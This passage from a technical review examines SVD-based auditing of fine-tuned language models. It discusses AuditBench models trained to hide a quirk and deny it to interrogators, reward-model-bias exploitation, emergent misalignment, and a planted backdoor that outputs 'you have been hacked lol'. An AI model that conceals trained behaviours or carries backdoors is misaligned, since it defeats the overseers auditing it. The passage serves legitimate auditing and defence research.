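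Labels about text fragments are very common. A search for words beginning with "end" or "conclusion" matches the labels of 43% of OLMo's directions, 40% of Qwen's and 38% of Llama's. Most of the labels in the appendix refer to punctuation, connecting words or texts that stop mid-word. Much of this comes from the procedure, which cuts every transcript at its most extreme token and instructs GPT-5.1 to describe that token as well as the text, so a label such as "truncated mid-sentence" mostly describes how the researchers prepared the text.

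The type of token can still be informative. Several Qwen labels describe a colon before a list or a detailed explanation, where the model may be preparing a step-by-step answer. But a direction whose activation peaks on commas in all kinds of text may have more to do with punctuation than with any behaviour an auditor would look for.

Keyword searches also introduce errors because they match the beginnings of words, so "ad" matches "adverb". "Space" appears in 13% of OLMo's results, presumably because it refers to blank spaces rather than astronomy.

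### The missing comparison with random directions

GPT-5.1 is instructed to give a pattern and has no option to report none, so it labels every direction, including any that have no particular meaning. The obvious control is to label random directions the same way and count the same keywords, but Zhong and Raghunathan report no such baseline for their counts.

An older experiment suggests that the control could matter a great deal. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons in BERT, an early language model. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and for 82% of 33 random directions, but for only 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. This is probably because similar sentences lie close together in the model's activation space, which can also make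 a random direction's token list look coherent.

The patterns also changed with the text. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when Bolukbasi and colleagues used questions from Quora, but to historical events with dates when they used sentences from Wikipedia. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, but the audit used a single mixture, mostly from WildChat.

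This was a small experiment on BERT's last layer, and a chat model may behave differently. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cites recent work by Korznikov and colleagues in which directions frozen at random values scored nearly as well as learned ones on several automated measures of interpretability.

Two features of WildChat make the problem worse. First, it contains outliers. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, found that requests for Midjourney prompts form a distinct outlying cluster in WildChat. Outlying texts are likely to be extreme along many directions, whether or not they are related to the fine-tuning. Second, WildChat contains many near-copies. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on simulating users, reports one template that recurs in 81,196 conversations. If 30 near-copies fill one end of a direction, the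 label will look very coherent but describe only a single template.

Comparing the three models controls for some of this, because all of them processed the same transcripts. The corpus alone can't explain why "Midjourney" appears in three times as many extreme transcripts for OLMo as for Llama. But the models come from different base models, which may represent the same texts differently. Testing random directions in each model would show how much of the contrast existed before fine-tuning.

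Even with a perfect baseline, the audit can find only behaviour that the transcripts elicit. In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a post about their method, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it cannot prove or disprove the existence of a backdoor, because the trigger may not occur in the transcripts. The backdoor's direction would still get two labels, based on whichever ordinary conversations lay furthest along it. The audit would also miss behaviour that appears only late in a long conversation, because it uses at most the first 1,500 characters.

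## Can a hidden behaviour be exposed by keeping only the first component?

Besides labelling directions, an auditor can edit the weights and question the edited model. In one experiment, researchers kept only the first component of each matrix in an adapter's update, and many models that had learned to hide a quirk then described it. The method worked well on models that had learned their quirk from documents and poorly on models that had learned it from example conversations. It is unclear why the method worked, because the experiment lacks several important comparisons.

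### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 model organisms for testing auditing methods. Each combines one of 14 hidden behaviours with one of two ways of teaching it and one of two ways of training the model not to confess it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others need a particular context. For example, one model inserts messages about AI welfare only when its input suggests that it is generating synthetic data. The main set uses Llama 3.3 70B, and a second set uses Qwen 3 14B. The adapters also make the models identify as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

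The *AuditBench* (2026) paper describes the two teaching methods. For transcript distillation, a version of Claude played PRISM-4 with the quirk, and the target model then trained on the resulting conversations, 6,000 per behaviour. Half were built around the quirk and half started from ordinary user messages. For synthetic document fine-tuning, the model trained on 40,000 documents per behaviour, describing a fictional world in which researchers have discovered the quirk in PRISM-4. The documents therefore describe the model's own behaviour explicitly, while the transcripts mostly give examples of it.

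This difference affects how readily the models confess. After the first stage, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for transcript-trained models.

The second stage suppressed these confessions. An automated interrogator questioned a model playing PRISM-4, sometimes forcing its reply to begin with words such as "Secret goal description:". In the supervised version, another model rewrote any reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for confessing, and the target trained on the cleaned conversations. The other version used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which pushes a model towards replies marked as good (here, denials) and away from those marked as bad (confessions). After KTO, the confession rates were about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones.

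### The truncation audit

A 2026 post, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, introduces the method and tests it on all 56 adapters:

1. Decompose the weight delta of every matrix in the adapter and keep only σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
2. Add these components to the base model and ask it 15 generic questions designed to draw out a confession.
3. Give the 15 answers to an investigator model, GPT-5, which proposes ten possible quirks.
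4. Have another language model judge whether any of the ten matches the real one.

The researchers ran the whole experiment nine times. The investigator succeeded on 85–98% of attempts with document-trained models and on 18–38% with transcript-trained ones.

The example is the model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, described in the earlier discussion of adapter spectra. One prompt was to imagine a private confession box and name a quirk the model would normally avoid mentioning. With the full adapter, the model wrote that it sometimes hedged too much on controversial topics. With the rank-1 adapter, it wrote that it suspected it was too agreeable towards users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and it suggested posing as an AI researcher to see whether its answers changed.

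That answer mentions neither Anthropic nor the rule about positive feedback, but an auditor could tell from it what to test next. This quirk is hard to find by ordinary questioning. AuditBench's investigator, an AI agent that chats freely with the target, rarely identified it without extra tools.

The post reports a higher average success rate than any tool in the AuditBench paper. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the quirk in about 37% of runs when it could only chat, and in just over half when it had the best tools. But that agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the truncation audit used GPT-5, so part of the difference may come from the investigator. The truncation audit also requires the base model's weights, which the other tools do not. But the GPT-5 investigator could not ask follow-up questions, which probably made quirks that depend on context harder to find.

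The post also does not say which models produced its success rates. The singular values it shows come from a Qwen adapter, whereas AuditBench's published tool results are for Llama. AuditBench's developers also had to retrain the KTO models after finding that some added an invented user message to the end of their replies. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had contained a user message where the assistant's reply should have been. The post does not say whether the researchers tested the original or retrained models, which could matter because user messages generated by an AuditBench model can reveal its quirk.

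### One component for the behaviour and the rest for denial

Most matrices in the Qwen adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers hypothesise that the strongest component holds the quirk and the weaker ones hold the effects of training the model not to confess it. If so, truncation would remove the denials and leave the quirk. They call the idea speculative and unverified, and say there is "no strong theoretical reason" for gradient descent to separate behaviours this way.

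The algebra of SVD shows when such a separation could happen. Suppose that the first stage of training adds 3abᵀ to a matrix and the second adds 1cdᵀ, where all four vectors have length one. If a is perpendicular to c and b is perpendicular to d, the sum has exactly these two components, and truncation removes the second stage completely. But suppose that both stages respond to the same input direction, so that d = b. The sum is then

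3abᵀ + cbᵀ = (3a + c)bᵀ,

which is a single component with strength √10. Truncation to rank 1 leaves it untouched, including everything from the second stage. Both stages train the model to answer as PRISM-4, so their inputs probably overlap. They are unlikely to be identical, though, since a request for advice differs from a demand for a confession. Real adapters probably fall between the two cases, with some of the training against confession left in the first component.

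Even perfectly separating the two stages would not fully separate the quirk from the denial, because the training data for each stage contain both. Claude generated the first-stage transcripts under instructions to deny having any quirk. In the fictional world behind the synthetic documents, PRISM-4 denies its quirk. The second stage mixes in 1,000 conversations that demonstrate the quirk, so the model does not lose it.

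Researchers could test the hypothesis by computing a separate delta for each training stage. AuditBench measured confession rates before the second stage, so weights from that point must have existed. Subtracting the base weights from these would give the first-stage delta, and subtracting these from the final weights would give the second-stage delta. If the hypothesis is right, the first component of the total delta should closely match the first-stage delta and have little in common with the second-stage one. The test would show whether truncation removes mainly the second stage, but not whether the first component controls the behaviour.

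### Other reasons a truncated model might confess

Keeping only the first component also makes the update smaller. A matrix with stable rank s keeps 1/s of its energy and therefore 1/√s of its norm, which is 82% at a stable rank of 1.5 and 71% at 2. Perhaps slightly weakening the whole update is enough to stop the model from denying the quirk, while its knowledge of the quirk survives. An update's strength can affect behaviour. When Jain and colleagues added a safety fine-tune at more than its normal strength, their model resisted jailbreaks better.

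The stable ranks give some reason to doubt that shrinkage is the main cause. Document-trained adapters have lower stable ranks, so truncation shrinks them less, yet they are the ones that confess. However, a small change in every matrix can add up across dozens of layers, and document-trained models were already more likely to confess, so only a direct comparison can settle the question.

The table lists the comparisons that would separate the hypothesis from its rivals.

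| Version of the adapter | Rival explanation it tests | Result that would favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole adapter, with each matrix scaled down to the norm of its first component | A weaker update is enough to stop the denials | Few confessions |
| Second component alone, scaled up to the strength of the first | Several components hold knowledge of the quirk | Few accurate confessions |
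| Random component as strong as the first | The investigator can guess common quirks without evidence | Few successful guesses |
| Whole adapter plus random noise as large as the part that truncation removes | The denial training is fragile, and any disturbance breaks it | Few confessions |
| Whole adapter, unchanged | The same questions and investigator succeed without truncation | Few successful guesses |

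The post doesn't report success rates for any of these versions. It quotes one evasive answer from a full adapter, which isn't enough to establish a rate. A model that rarely confesses can still succeed when it has 15 chances. If it confesses on 2% of questions and its answers are independent, the probability that it confesses at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. This is only a rough guide to how well the full document-trained adapters would do after KTO, because AuditBench's test prompts differ from the post's questions.

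Investigators could have named some quirks by guessing, because several of the 14 are common faults of chat models. An investigator with ten guesses might well include flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, or inventing citations for any model. Guessing cannot explain the main result, however. Both groups of models have the same 14 quirks, and success was as low as 18% in the transcript-trained group, so the chance rate is probably no higher than that. Guessing could still account for much of the success in that group.

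Nine repetitions make the averages more stable, but they do not replace these comparisons. They measure only how much the results vary when the same models answer again and the investigator guesses again. The result might still change if the adapters were retrained or 14 other quirks were chosen.

Two other methods expose hidden behaviours without discarding any components. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a conference paper on rank-1 truncation, also introduces adversarial decoding, which compares the fine-tuned model's next-token scores with a reference model's and amplifies the differences. This brings out tokens that the fine-tuned model would rarely produce. Adversarial decoding performs as well as truncation on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds an adapter that trains models to report their learned behaviours, and claims better results on AuditBench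 than all the black-box and white-box tools it was compared with.

The conference paper's abstract concludes from the truncation results that the behavioural changes are "geometrically concentrated". Adversarial decoding weakens this inference because it can recover the hidden information with every component still in place. For document-trained models, the truncation results support the narrower claim that the first components together hold enough information for the model to describe its quirk. The results do not show that the other components lack this information or that they produce the denials.

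### Why transcript-trained models revealed less

One of the post's two explanations for the gap is a difference in self-knowledge. The post reports that before the second stage, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%, slightly more than the 51% and 9% reported by Sheshadri and colleagues. At best, truncation would restore a model to its state before the second stage, and a transcript-trained model in that state still rarely describes its quirk.

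This explanation is plausible, but the average confession rate alone doesn't account for such poor results. If every transcript-trained model confessed on 10.5% of questions independently, 81% of them would confess at least once in 15 answers, but the investigator succeeded at most 38% of the time. A few models may have made most of the confessions, since the AuditBench paper reports that most transcript-trained models did not confess reliably even before the second stage. Or truncation may have failed to restore the earlier state.

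The other explanation is that transcript-trained adapters tend to have higher stable ranks. The quirk and the denial training may therefore be spread over several components, in which case truncation to rank 1 cannot separate them. Truncation also removes more of an update with a higher stable rank, so it may remove part of the quirk itself, even if no component specialises in denial.

Asking the models the same 15 questions before the second stage would help separate these explanations. If the transcript-trained models did no better at that point, truncation had little to recover. If they did much better, the geometry of the final adapter would be a more likely cause. Comparing models within each group would also help, because if geometry is the cause, lower stable ranks should go with higher success even among models taught by the same method.

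### Confessing a behaviour and showing it

A document-trained model could describe PRISM-4's quirk as a fact it had read, without behaving that way itself. Rank-1 truncation might then preserve the description but lose the behaviour, and the audit would count this as a success. A transcript-trained model might keep its quirk after truncation but be unable to describe it, which the audit would count as a failure.

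AuditBench measures whether a model mentions its quirk separately from whether it displays it. One classifier counts only explicit mentions of the quirk, not replies that merely display it. To measure the behaviour itself, the developers tested each model in 50 scenarios meant to bring out the quirk and scored how strongly it appeared from 1 to 10. All 56 full models scored well above the base model. Repeating this test with the rank-1 adapters would show whether their first components carry the behaviour, but the post reports no such scores.

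The truncation audit may have picked up some behaviours directly, because an overt quirk can show in the answer to almost any question. This fits the success rates, which were high for models that agree with mistaken users or try to form emotional bonds, and low for quirks that depend on context, such as adding security flaws to reward functions. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent also found emotional bonding easily through ordinary conversation, so truncation does well on some behaviours that are easy to find without it.

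Another method tests a model's behaviour rather than its admissions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained seven AuditBench models on 200 examples of a behaviour related to each one's quirk, updating only a random fraction of the adapter's parameters. The AuditBench models learned the related behaviour more readily than the ordinary Qwen 3 14B given the same training, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the parameters could change.

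All seven models learned their quirks from transcripts and then went through KTO. They came from the group in which rank-1 truncation did poorly, and they included the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Failing to find a quirk by truncation is therefore weak evidence that a model has none. But Kane and colleagues chose models that clearly showed their quirks, and their method requires the auditor to suspect a behaviour in advance, whereas truncation starts from generic questions.

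### A model with 52 biases

Each AuditBench model has one planted quirk, which favours a method that keeps one component, so the researchers also tested a model with many quirks. This model comes from an auditing project for which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public replication. It had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models and how to exploit them. One supposed bias favours numbers with a decimal place, so the model might write that August has 31.0 days.

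The questions were nearly the same as before. The investigator again had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the 52 biases. The researchers also checked whether the investigator worked out that reward models were the common cause.

| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified | Investigator mentioned reward models | Mentions of "reward model" in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
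| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |

This adapter has higher stable ranks than the AuditBench adapters, so the researchers suggest that its behaviours are spread over more components and that auditors should choose how many to keep accordingly. The result fits that suggestion, but the post calls the experiment brief and preliminary.

The numbers are too small to show even that two components work better than one. If the ten guesses at each rank were independent, a difference of 0 versus 3 correct, or a larger one, would arise by chance about one time in five. All ten guesses come from the same set of answers, so they are not independent and the evidence is even weaker. An investigator might also get some right by luck, since there are 52 biases to hit and many are about style and formatting. The mentions of reward models in the model's answers are more specific, but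 there are only three even at rank 3.

The test also cannot show which components hold the biases. Each row adds one component per matrix to those in the row above, so the update also grows. A scaled-down adapter might show the same improvement. Testing the second and third components separately, at equal strength, would show whether either holds information that the first lacks.

The post stops at rank 3 and gives no result for the full adapter. If some of the weaker components encode the training not to confess, the number of identified biases should rise and then fall as more components are added back. A steady rise to full rank would suggest that truncation only removes information. The same measurement on AuditBench's document-trained models would be more useful, because truncation clearly exposes something there.

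Running the test on a fully fine-tuned model would also help, since the post leaves that case open. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune, the first component held 4.2% of the energy on average, so keeping only that component would shrink a typical matrix's update to about a fifth of its norm. An auditor would have to keep many more components to preserve most of the change, and would probably also keep more of any training against confession.

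## What does a model lose when the small components are cut?

The audit of the AuditBench adapters truncated each update and checked whether a hidden quirk appeared. To measure what truncation removes, one can vary the number of components kept, k, and test several abilities at each value. With k = 0 the result is the base model, and with every component it is the fine-tuned model. Plotting each ability against k shows whether it returns with the largest components or only with the small ones.

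If a(k) is the model's score with k components, the fraction of the fine-tune's effect that has returned is

recovery(k) = (a(k) − a(0)) / (a(all) − a(0)).

This is only useful for scores that the fine-tune changed noticeably, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

The curve need not rise steadily. Suppose that a small change y in a layer's output raises some score by c·y, where the vector c depends on the later layers. For an input x, the fine-tune then changes the score by

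c·ΔWx = σ₁(c·u₁)(v₁·x) + σ₂(c·u₂)(v₂·x) + …,

and truncation keeps the first k terms. SVD sorts the components by σ alone, although the other two factors can vary widely and can make a term negative. Cutting a component with a negative term raises the score. Each behaviour has its own c and its own inputs, so the same component can be decisive for one behaviour and irrelevant to another.

### Truncation as compression

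An early reason to truncate weight changes was to save storage. *D-QRELO* (2026) calculates that if a compressed delta takes a fraction ρ of the model's size M, then K fine-tunes of one base model take (1 + ρK)M instead of KM. With ρ = 1/10, twenty fine-tunes fit in the space of three full models.

*BitDelta* (2024) truncated the weight change ΔW of Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and found that the low-rank version failed to capture the whole fine-tune. BitDelta's own method keeps only the sign of each entry of ΔW, along with a scaling factor.

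A rough calculation shows why storing only the sign of each entry can work better than keeping the strongest components. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, one bit per entry takes as much space as 128 components stored in 16-bit numbers. If the entries look like Gaussian noise, the signs preserve 2/π of the energy (about 64%), while the 128 strongest components preserve about 11%. Real weight changes have more of their energy in the strongest components than noise does, which narrows the difference.

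Later methods kept more of the small components but stored them less precisely. Delta-CoMe (2024), as described in *Skill Weaving* (2026), decomposes each delta and chooses the precision of the singular vectors according to their singular values. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on code and mathematics, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The compressed update from full fine-tuning beat LoRA on every task. Code and mathematics may therefore need more directions than a small adapter provides, but LoRA also trains differently, which could explain some of the gap.

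### Shortcuts that disappear before the task

Some of what a model learns in fine-tuning is unwanted, although any loss of behaviour counts as a defect in compression. For example, a classifier can learn a shortcut, a cue that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't justify it. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, an ICML workshop paper, Sun and Troitskii (2026) tested whether truncation removes shortcuts before it damages task performance. They fully fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-7B) on four datasets, with three random seeds each.

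| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | It mentions an identity group |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | They share many words |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | They share many words |
| FEVER | Does the evidence support the claim? | They share long passages |

For each model, they measured overall accuracy and the accuracy gap between the majority group, where the shortcut usually helps, and the minority group, where it misleads. They then kept between 90% and 5% of each weight matrix's components.

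In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation narrowed the gap while lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The best level always kept between 5% and 20% of the components. For most matrices in the smallest model, which have 896 components, that is roughly 45 to 180, far more than the single component in the AuditBench experiment. The gap shrank by between 23% (Gemma on MNLI) and 68% (the smallest Qwen model on CivilComments), and by more than 30% in 11 of the 12 cases. According to the abstract, the reduction on CivilComments is up to fivefold for the same loss of accuracy, but 68% is only about threefold.

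A model can lose accuracy on the majority group even when its overall accuracy is stable. The test sets give the groups equal weight, so with two groups the overall accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies. If it stays at 81% while the gap falls from, say, 20 points to 6, accuracy drops from 91% to 84% in the majority group and rises from 71% to 78% in the minority group. Removing a shortcut should have this effect, but in ordinary use, where majority cases are more common, the truncated model could make more mistakes than the original.

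Truncation itself needs no labels, and Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free. However, they chose the truncation level that reduced the gap most, and measuring the gap requires group labels. Choosing the best level also tends to exaggerate the improvement if the same test data are used to choose the level and report the result.

### What the controls rule out

Sun and Troitskii propose that the strongest components of ΔW serve the task and the weaker ones the shortcut. To test whether the choice of components matters, they compared normal truncation, which keeps the k largest components, with keeping the k smallest (bottom-k) or k chosen at random (random-k). On CivilComments, bottom-k destroyed accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, and random-k fell between bottom-k and normal truncation. Normal truncation had the smallest gap at a given accuracy, so the result depends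 on which components are kept as well as how many.

These controls do not rule out that a weaker update would have the same effect. In the four MLP layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, capturing 90% of the energy required the largest 73–78% of the components. Keeping only the largest 10% therefore discards at least a third of the energy, and probably much more, which moves the model a long way back towards its base. Any such shrinkage might weaken a shortcut before it weakens performance on the task. Tian and colleagues, for example, improved scores on the trained task simply by shrinking the updates.

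Random-k is a partial test of this. If it keeps each component with probability p, the average result is pΔW, a uniformly weakened update. But a single draw deviates from that average, and the expected energy of the deviation is p(1 − p) times that of ΔW. At p = ½, the deviation has as much expected energy as the average update. This noise alone could make random-k do worse than normal truncation. Adding pΔW to the base model for several values of p would be a clean comparison and need no SVD. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that selective removal of the shortcut, partial return to the base model or a mixture of both could explain each result.

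As a control, Sun and Troitskii used LoRA to test whether limiting the rank during training has the same effect as cutting components afterwards. They trained adapters on CivilComments with ranks from 16 to 256. The adapters that matched full fine-tuning in accuracy did not have a smaller gap, and the low-rank ones with a smaller gap had also learned the task less well. A low-rank update is therefore not enough to reduce the gap, however it is produced. Sun and Troitskii did not truncate the trained adapters, so the comparison can't show whether the adapters have a similar division between strong and weak components.

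In the last control, the shortcut was the dominant signal. Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review in the training data and none of the positive ones. On a test set where the marker was equally common in both classes, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 51%, with a gap of 83 points, while the base model scored 88% with almost no gap. Truncation raised accuracy and reduced the gap. With 5% of the components remaining, accuracy was 87% and the gap was about 4 points.

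Sun and Troitskii predicted this pattern, but the prediction is easy to satisfy. The fine-tuned model's figures imply an accuracy of about 93% in the majority group and 10% in the minority group, while the base model has about 88% in both. Almost any gradual change from the fine-tuned model back to the base model raises average accuracy and narrows the gap between the groups.

Cutting the smallest 80% of the components reduced the gap by only about 24%. Most of this shortcut's effect remained, so shortcuts don't always lie in the small components. This couldn't be predicted from the distribution of singular values, which was nearly the same for all five datasets.

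### One amplified component in reinforcement learning

Claims for the first component are much stronger in studies of reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that this component recovers 99.17% of reasoning performance on average, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that were mostly trained on mathematics with rewards for correct answers.

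This is not plain truncation, because the experiment also multiplies the first component until it is as large as the whole update:

W = W_base + (‖ΔW‖ / σ₁) σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

For a model trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the first component had on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or less than 4% of its energy (the squared norm). The experiment therefore made it about five times stronger to match the full update's norm. Performance rose quickly with the multiplier and peaked at about 70% of the full norm, still more than three times the component's original strength. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, the component would have too little effect without this rescaling. The result shows that one direction can be enough if it is strong enough, but not that the other components contribute nothing to the original model.

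The 99% figure also measures relative accuracy, the edited model's score divided by the fully trained model's score. This differs from recovery because the base model can already solve many problems. If the base model scores 60% and the trained model 80%, the base model has a relative accuracy of 75% but a recovery of zero. The difference is small near 100% but matters for the other training methods.

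The next table gives relative accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger one, either by copying the stronger model's answers or by getting corrections to its own.

| Training | Average norm of update | First component's share of norm | First component only | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, copied answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 23.25% |
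| Distillation, own answers | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 80.25% | 89.25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 12.25% | 46.75% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 74.5% | 88.25% | 93.25% |
| Reinforcement (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning and distillation need many components, whereas reinforcement learning needs one. But a relative accuracy of 2.5% is probably far below that of the base model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 62% on this benchmark after only 5% of a DAPO run. If so, the edit damaged the model rather than just failing to restore what it had learned. Rescaling multiplied the first component of the supervised update by about 13. A large update tolerates this much less well than a small one, and the supervised update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update.

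The last column is also surprising, because the smallest tenth of the components can hold at most a tenth of the energy, yet the supervised model lost more than half of its accuracy without them. Sun and Troitskii's classifiers lost almost no accuracy when 80–95% of the components were removed. Long solutions may be more fragile than single labels, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. The loss could also come from parameters outside the weight matrices, such as the normalisation factors, if the edited model kept their old values. Adding back all the components in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

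Better evidence that reinforcement learning can work through one direction per matrix comes from a report cited in *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where rank-1 LoRA adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Training itself determined the strength of the direction in those adapters. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* suggests why one direction may be enough. When the base model was given the first 20 tokens of a solution by the rank-1 model, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. Much of the gain may therefore come from starting solutions differently, which is a narrower change than learning new mathematics.

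When the researchers added other strong components to the base model one at a time, several also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first component did. Several components may hold overlapping versions of the same change.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that rank-1 versions closely match trained checkpoints on mathematics problems. It reports that the first component explains most of the update's variance. This is hard to reconcile with an energy share below 4%, unless the variance is measured across checkpoints.

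Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning avoids the "principal" directions of the base weights. This does not contradict the results above, which concern the principal directions of ΔW. For example, if the base matrix is [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and training adds [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], the update's only component lies along the weaker direction of the base matrix. Zhu and colleagues identified the base model's principal weights as the largest entries of a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. When they allowed only these weights to change, training progressed more slowly than under any other restriction they tried.

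### Abilities that fall when reasoning returns

A mathematics score doesn't measure a model's other abilities. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* tested five models on instruction following (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench), before and after replacing each model's update with its rescaled first component. The table compares one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its base model.

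| Benchmark | Base model | Full update | Rescaled first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 78.66 | 78.18 | 74.64 |
| MMLU | 74.64 | 74.29 | 71.15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.01 | 52.93 | 49.57 |
| SafetyBench | 78.34 | 77.41 | 73.22 |

Keeping only the first component recovered 58% of the gain on MMLU-Pro, but left the model 3 to 5 points below the base model on the other three benchmarks. The scores have margins of error of one to two points, but across the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, 15 of 16 scores were lower than with the full update, by about 3 to 7 points.

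*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* infers that the other components maintain the model's knowledge and safety. In the example, however, the base model already had both without any update. A simpler explanation is that amplifying the first component disturbs them. The smaller components could also correct side effects of the first one. Removing the smaller components without rescaling the first would help distinguish these possibilities.

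The fifth model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had gone through supervised training, reinforcement learning and then distillation. Keeping only its rescaled first component raised the safety score from 45 to 66 and both knowledge scores by about 6 points, but lowered the instruction-following score by 3. The discarded components seem to have been lowering the model's scores on three of the four benchmarks.

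### When the unwanted part comes first

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that the unwanted part of a fine-tune is sometimes the largest component, which cutting the small ones would leave in place. They studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

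Their argument resembles the earlier one about a signal that all training inputs share. They assume that every example pushes the weights along the same component, which represents a malicious persona, and also teaches some of the task. The task's contribution is spread over r directions because there are many kinds of insecure code. If the average push towards the persona has size a and the average push towards the task has size m, the match between the first component of ΔW and the persona is at least

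1 − 2m / (a√r),

apart from noise that shrinks as the dataset grows. The match is the product of two absolute cosines, one for the read directions and one for the written directions. With a persona push five times as large as the task push and r = 16, it is at least 0.9. With equal pushes and r = 4, the guarantee is zero, so the theorem says nothing about which part comes first.

To test this, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, recorded the first component of each matrix's update and discarded the adapter. They then trained again from the start, removing the part of each gradient that lay along that component. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, this cut the rate of coherent but misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0% to zero, while the rate of insecure code fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. For a smaller model trained on bad medical advice,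 the method cut the misalignment rate from 2.7% to 0.5%.

The experiment suggests that the largest component carried much of the unwanted behaviour, in contrast to the CivilComments result. It doesn't show that the rest of the original update was enough for the task, because retraining lets the model find new directions for it.

The training data may explain the difference. The insecure-code dataset expressed the same persona in every example, and the review marker appeared in every negative review. Mentions of identity groups are a much less reliable sign of toxicity. If the persona's consistency put it in the first component, cutting the small components of the insecure-code update would probably leave the persona in place.

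## What happens when single components are removed?

Truncation removes many weak components at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Component ablation and activation orthogonalisation are more selective. If either edit stops a behaviour without harming the model's other abilities, that behaviour depended on the removed part. Researchers have used such edits to disable backdoors, restore knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned, and reduce forgetting after fine-tuning. But none of these experiments removed the components of ΔW one at a time.

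### What removal can prove

Suppose a model gives an attacker's chosen answer whenever the total push towards it exceeds some threshold, and two components each contribute 3 to that total. If the threshold is 5, the behaviour needs both components, so removing either one stops it. If the threshold is 2, one component is enough, so the behaviour continues when only one is removed.

If removing a component eliminates a behaviour, this shows that the component was necessary for the behaviour, but not that it was sufficient. If the behaviour persists, the component may still have contributed to it, because another component may have the same effect. A component found to be necessary is necessary only in the current model, since further training could bring the behaviour back through other components.

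*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests whether one direction in the activations of an 80-layer language model is sufficient and necessary for a type of response the paper labels "derail". The direction did not come from a weight change. Adding it was enough to produce derailed answers. Removing it at every layer cut the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the researchers swapped the prompts used to find the direction with those used to test it. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers, respectively. The direction clearly matters, but the model sometimes derails without it.

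A removal can also fail because the behaviour wasn't there to begin with. *The Pain Axis* (2026) removed directions that could make models express distress, and 24 of 25 models behaved much as before. But before the removal, these models had mostly agreed with the user or denied having feelings, so there was no distress to remove.

### Removing backdoors from image-and-text models

The strongest removal result for ΔW comes from models that answer questions about images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In the main experiments, training changed only the connector, a small network that passes image features to the language model. Each model trained on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% poisoned. The models learned to output "you have been hacked lol" when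 an image contained the trigger.

The defender has the suspect weights, the original weights and a few clean examples. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute ΔW for each matrix and take its ten leading read directions.
2. Train a reference model from the original weights for eight steps, using 64 clean examples, and take the ten leading read directions of its update.
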